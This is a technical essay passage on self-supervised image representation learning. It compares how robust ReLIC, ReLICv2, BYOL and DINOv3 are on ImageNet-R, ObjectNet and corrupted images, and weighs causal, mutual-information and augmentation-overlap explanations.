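ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. These differences are closer than noise to what people ordinarily mean by a change of style. ReLIC misclassified 77.4% of the images and SimCLR 81.7%. With a target encoder, ReLIC misclassified 76.2% and BYOL 77.0%. The supervised network, which was trained on labels, misclassified 63.9%, at least 12 percentage points less than any of the self-supervised networks.

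The supervised figure is doubtful, though. Two years later, Tomasev and colleagues gave the same results for SimCLR, BYOL and ReLIC with a target encoder, but put the supervised network's accuracy at 24.0%, an error of 76.0%. That reduces the deficit of that version of ReLIC from 12.3 points to 0.2. Neither paper explains the change. The supervised classifier may have chosen among only the collection's 200 classes in one case and among all thousand in the other. With either figure, ReLIC didn't beat supervised training on renditions, and it misclassified about three in four images.

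### What ReLICv2 added

ReLICv2, which uses extra views and removes backgrounds, reached 77.1% on ordinary photographs. This was slightly better than a supervised ResNet-50 trained with the same augmentations, though Tomasev and colleagues acknowledge that newer training recipes also improve the supervised network. The table gives accuracies. ObjectNet's pictures have different viewpoints and backgrounds from ImageNet's. Both versions of ReLIC use a target encoder.

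| Method | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 76.5% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 6.1% | 26.6% |
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 42.8% | 23.0% | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| ReLIC | 74.8% | 44.5% | 23.8% | 9.1% | 23.8% |
| ReLICv2 | 77.1% | 44.8% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 25.9% |

Compared with ReLIC, ReLICv2 gained 2.3 points on ordinary photographs but only 0.3 on damaged ones and 0.1 on renditions. Its average accuracy fell from 40.2% to 37.2% under noise but rose from 52.8% to 55.4% under weather effects. On ObjectNet, where the backgrounds are new and removing them ought to help most, it gained 2.1 points, about the same as on ordinary photographs, and remained behind the supervised network. Background removal, the augmentation that comes closest to setting style to a fixed value, therefore brought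 no visible extra protection against new backgrounds.

Results got worse when Tomasev and colleagues replaced ImageNet with a larger collection of 300 million images. After the longest training run, accuracy was 71.4% on ordinary photographs, 33.5% on damaged ones and 20.3% on renditions. They suggest that the test sets, which all derive from ImageNet's classes, resemble ImageNet more than the larger collection. If so, robustness scores partly measure how similar the training images are to the test images, a factor the causal graph does not include.

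ReLICv2 succeeded more clearly as a general-purpose representation. Fine-tuned on 1% of ImageNet's labels, it reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for a network trained only on those labels. It did best on seven of 11 other datasets under linear evaluation. In classifying car models, for instance, its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 66.7% for an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels.

Mitrovic and colleagues also used ReLIC to train an agent on 57 Atari games, with small screen shifts and intensity changes as augmentations. The agent beat the human benchmark in 51 games, compared with 49 when it used SimCLR, BYOL or CURL, another contrastive method. ReLIC had no critic in these runs, so the penalty acted directly on the encoder's output, and the earlier worry that a critic might hide style that the encoder keeps does not apply. But the games looked the same in testing as in training,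 so this result measures usefulness and gives little evidence about robustness.

### Isolating the penalty

None of these comparisons varies only the penalty. ReLIC also differs from SimCLR in its critic and its choice of wrong candidates, and BYOL has no contrastive term. The 2022 experiment that gave SimCLR the same views as ReLICv2 measured accuracy only on ordinary photographs.

A proper ablation would train otherwise identical encoders with several values of the weight α, including zero, and repeat each run a few times. It would have to compare robustness at equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, since a better network tends to make fewer mistakes everywhere. Even a clear gain from a larger α wouldn't show that the causal explanation is correct, because any good regulariser might produce one. CO2's penalty, for example, is almost the same as ReLIC's but has a different rationale.

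The causal explanation would gain more support if robustness depended on which changes the augmentations simulate. If all the encoders were trained without colour distortion, the benefit of a large α should disappear for changes of colour but remain for changes of position, and f(X) should become less stable under recolouring. If the benefit were instead the same for every kind of change, as ReLIC's lead over SimCLR roughly is, a general explanation such as smoothness would fit better than simulated intervention.

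Some of the experiments with background masks come close to this kind of test, although they too report only ordinary accuracy. ReLICv2's accuracy fell from 75.4% to at most 74.4% when Tomasev and colleagues replaced its masks with rectangles in the centre of the picture, and to 70.8% when they used masks of scattered random points that kept only a tenth of the picture. Accuracy clearly depends on whether a mask preserves the object, which supports the distinction between content and background. But hiding the background raised accuracy by 0.2 points, while hiding parts of the object lowered it by several times as much. BYOL gained a similar 0.3 points from removing a tenth of the backgrounds, so even this benefit doesn't depend on ReLIC's loss.

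### Robustness at the current scale

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* describes self-supervised networks with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 1.7 billion images. That is about 300 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50 and more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet.

Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, explain how networks in the DINO family learn. A student network and a teacher network receive different views of one picture, and each turns its view into a list of probabilities. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Training brings the student's probabilities $p_s$ closer to the teacher's probabilities $p_t$ by minimising their cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

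$$H(p_t, p_s) = H(p_t) + \mathrm{KL}(p_t, p_s).$$

The student can only reduce the second part, which has the same form as ReLIC's penalty. ReLIC's probabilities refer to candidate photographs, whereas here the meaning of each output is learned during training. So the method trains for invariance across views, but it was not derived from a causal graph.

*DINOv3* (2025) repeats the usual test, in which a linear classifier is trained on top of a frozen encoder using ordinary ImageNet photographs. The Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images. Lower is better in the last column.

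| Encoder | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 30.0 |

DINOv3 gained only about one point over DINOv2 on ordinary photographs but ten on renditions and nearly thirteen on ObjectNet. It also has the best score on damaged pictures. The best supervised network, with 22 billion parameters and billions of labelled images, reached 94.3% on renditions and 74.3% on ObjectNet, but under a slightly different procedure. These results are not a controlled comparison between training with and without labels, because the networks also differ in size, data and architecture.

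Size alone doesn't explain the scores, since Web-DINO also has 7 billion parameters and is 15 points behind DINOv3 on ImageNet-R. Data could explain much of the difference. DINOv3's 1.7 billion training images presumably include many drawings and bad photographs. If so, ImageNet-R is a new distribution for the linear classifier but not for the encoder. Rosenfeld and colleagues made the same point about labelled data that cover the whole range of styles.

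One result does look like the invariance described in the causal argument. The test pairs archival photographs of Amsterdam buildings with modern street views of the same buildings, taken decades later with different cameras, light and surroundings. DINOv3 scored 56.5, the Perception Encoder 23.1 and SigLIP 2 15.5. Training a model to recognize two views of the same picture seems to preserve individual identity better than training it on captions, which rarely identify the particular house shown.

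People still attribute such robustness to the augmentations without testing that explanation. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector built on DINOv3 that withstands compression, shrinking, noise and blur better than other detectors. The paper suggests that this robustness comes from DINOv3's training, whose augmentations include scaling and blur. This explanation is plausible for scaling and blur, but for noise it has the same difficulty as it does with ReLIC's results.

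The cause of robustness is even harder to trace in newer encoders. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, train a smaller network to imitate DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and SAM 3 together, so any robustness it has comes partly from captions and other human labelling.

### Mutual information

Before the causal explanation, the usual theoretical justification for contrastive learning was that it increases mutual information. For a loss over K candidates, the information that the representations z and z′ of two views share satisfies, under certain conditions,

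$$I(z; z') \ge \log K - E[\ell],$$

where ℓ is the InfoNCE loss. A constant representation has a loss of log K, so the guaranteed information is zero. As the loss falls, the guarantee rises, but never above log K. For ReLIC's batches of 4,096 photographs the ceiling is 8.3, whereas telling apart all 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet takes 14.1.

The more serious problem is that the amount of mutual information doesn't determine how useful a representation is. Mitrovic and colleagues cite Tschannen and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that accuracy on later tasks depends more on the encoder's architecture than on the bound on mutual information it achieves. This is to be expected, because reversibly scrambling a representation leaves mutual information unchanged but can make the representation useless to a linear classifier, as Meng and colleagues showed in their experiment with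 changes of coordinates.

Mutual information also doesn't by itself distinguish the animal from the ground. In the earlier collection of four photographs, a cow and a camel each appear on grass and on sand. If the augmentations leave the ground unchanged, the mutual information between views is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for both an encoder of the ground and an encoder of the animal. If they repaint the ground at random, it drops to zero for the ground encoder and stays the same for the animal encoder. So the information account can accommodate augmentations, but it needs another theory to determine which ones to use.

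The causal account is compatible with this one, although Mitrovic and colleagues present it as an alternative. ReLIC's contrastive term is an InfoNCE loss, so the same bound applies to it. That term increases mutual information, while the causal graph is a claim about which information will remain reliable. A defender of the information account could correctly reply that it requires fewer assumptions about how images arise, but for the same reason it predicts nothing about robustness.

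### Overlap between photographs

The transfer theorem does not explain why a linear classifier with few labels should be accurate. According to the theory of augmentation overlap, it should be accurate because training representations to agree across augmentations brings those of the same class closer together.

Mitrovic and colleagues in fact rely on overlap for their own guarantee of accuracy. They adapt a theorem by Saunshi and others from 2019 about a classifier that compares each picture with the average representation of every class. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero only if the right class wins by a required margin. It bounds the classifier's loss at a margin of 1 by its loss at a stricter margin,

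$$\gamma = 1 + A\,\sigma_f,$$

where σ_f measures the spread of the representations and A collects the other factors. The earlier theorem *assumed* a small spread within classes. The ReLIC paper's concentration lemma, with its overlapping balls, is supposed to deliver it. As before, this gains nothing if the distances between classes shrink in the same proportion.

The two theories therefore explain different parts of the result, but they imply different choices of augmentation. The causal argument requires augmentations that never change content, while overlap theory favours ones strong enough to make two different cars indistinguishable, as when both crops show a tyre. Such crops lose most of what was in the picture. The best causal reply is that a crop only has to preserve the answers to the tasks people will actually set. The theorem then holds if every task is about broad classes like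 "car", but instance discrimination was attractive because it seemed to remove the need to guess future tasks.

### Transfer without discarding style

Shen and colleagues argued in *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) that contrastive representations can transfer between domains, such as photographs and drawings, without being domain-invariant, even though removing whatever distinguishes the domains seems like the natural approach. The spectral version of overlap theory shows how this is possible.

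Suppose a collection contains photographs and drawings of cows and camels. Record in a matrix how strongly the augmented versions of each kind of picture overlap with those of every other kind. Let the overlap be 0.84 within a kind, 0.10 between different animals in the same medium, 0.05 between a photograph and a drawing of the same animal, and 0.01 if both animal and medium differ. According to spectral theories, an encoder with few outputs keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues of this matrix. One of these is constant, and the others are:

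| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Medium (photograph or drawing) | 0.84 + 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.88 |
| Animal (cow or camel) | 0.84 − 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.78 |
| Their combination | 0.84 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.70 |

With three outputs, the encoder keeps the constant, the medium and the animal. A classifier trained only on photographs learns to use the output for the animal, because the output for the medium is the same for every photograph and can't help separate the animals. The output for the animal means the same for drawings, so the classifier works on them too, even though the encoder records the medium more strongly than the animal.

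A fourth output would record the combination, which separates cows from camels in photographs but has the opposite sign in drawings. A classifier that weights the two outputs by their eigenvalues would still classify drawings correctly, but with a margin of 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08, compared with 0.78 + 0.70 = 1.48 for photographs. The margin for drawings stays positive as long as photographs overlap more with drawings of the same animal than with drawings of the other one.

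This contradicts the common summary of the causal argument, that a robust representation must discard style, but it doesn't contradict the transfer theorem. An encoder that records both the animal and the medium gives the same prediction of the animal under every intervention on the medium, so it is invariant for the real target. It isn't invariant for the instance label, which ReLIC uses as a proxy, but the theorem establishes only that invariance for the proxy is sufficient for invariance for the real target, not that it is necessary.

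There is also some evidence that real encoders behave this way. Tomasev and colleagues cite image reconstructions showing that contrastive networks' representations retained more of the background and style than those of supervised networks. They regard this as a defect and built ReLICv2 to correct it. Yet in their results, BYOL, which doesn't use masks to remove the background, already beat supervised training on corrupted images and sketches. On the causal argument, style in a representation remains a risk even when it does no harm in a particular test. For example, a classifier trained on cows that appear mostly in photographs and camels that appear mostly in drawings would probably use the output that encodes the medium to tell the animals apart.

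### Large datasets in place of hand-made augmentations

If augmentations work because they simulate interventions, removing them should hurt performance. Moutakanni and colleagues challenged this in 2024 by training self-supervised models at scale without hand-made augmentations. Sunagad and colleagues also say that larger datasets need less augmentation, but they kept colour and brightness changes in all their own experiments because smaller datasets still require them.

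Those experiments show which part of the training signal matters when the data are limited to ImageNet. The test was to match corresponding points on different objects of one kind, such as the left ear of one cat with the left ear of another. Sunagad and colleagues changed one ingredient of DINO training at a time and counted how often the frozen features found the right place:

| Training signal | Points matched correctly |
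|---|---|
| Two large crops of one picture | 31.2% |
| The same crop twice, with different colours | 20.1% |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 10.6% |
| Crops of two pictures of the same class | 7.3% |
| Predicting hidden patches, without comparing views | 6.8% |
| Two large and eight small crops | 32.0% |
| The same, plus predicting hidden patches | 42.5% |

Changing only the colours was much worse than also moving the crop. This fits the causal argument, because two views with the same layout can be matched by layout alone. The result for two pictures of the same class is more awkward. Such pairs share the class and vary almost everything else, including the position and shape of an ear, so the network has little reason to represent these details. The pairs therefore left only the class as content and made everything that the test required style, even though natural variation sounds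 like an ideal intervention on style and is surely more realistic than cropping.

Predicting hidden patches failed on its own at this scale but added ten points when combined with view matching. The causal argument doesn't cover this training signal well, because patch prediction rewards the encoder for keeping local detail, including texture and background.

In a small image collection, recolouring a photograph is the only way to show the same animal in a different light, but a very large collection contains many pictures that differ mainly in their lighting. A network may learn from these which changes are unimportant. On this reading, natural variation replaces the artificial interventions and the causal argument still holds. However, the argument defines style using pairs of images known to share content, and the network isn't told which of these pictures do. The only such pairs it still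 gets are crops of the same picture, which change the framing but leave the colours, lighting and background as they were.
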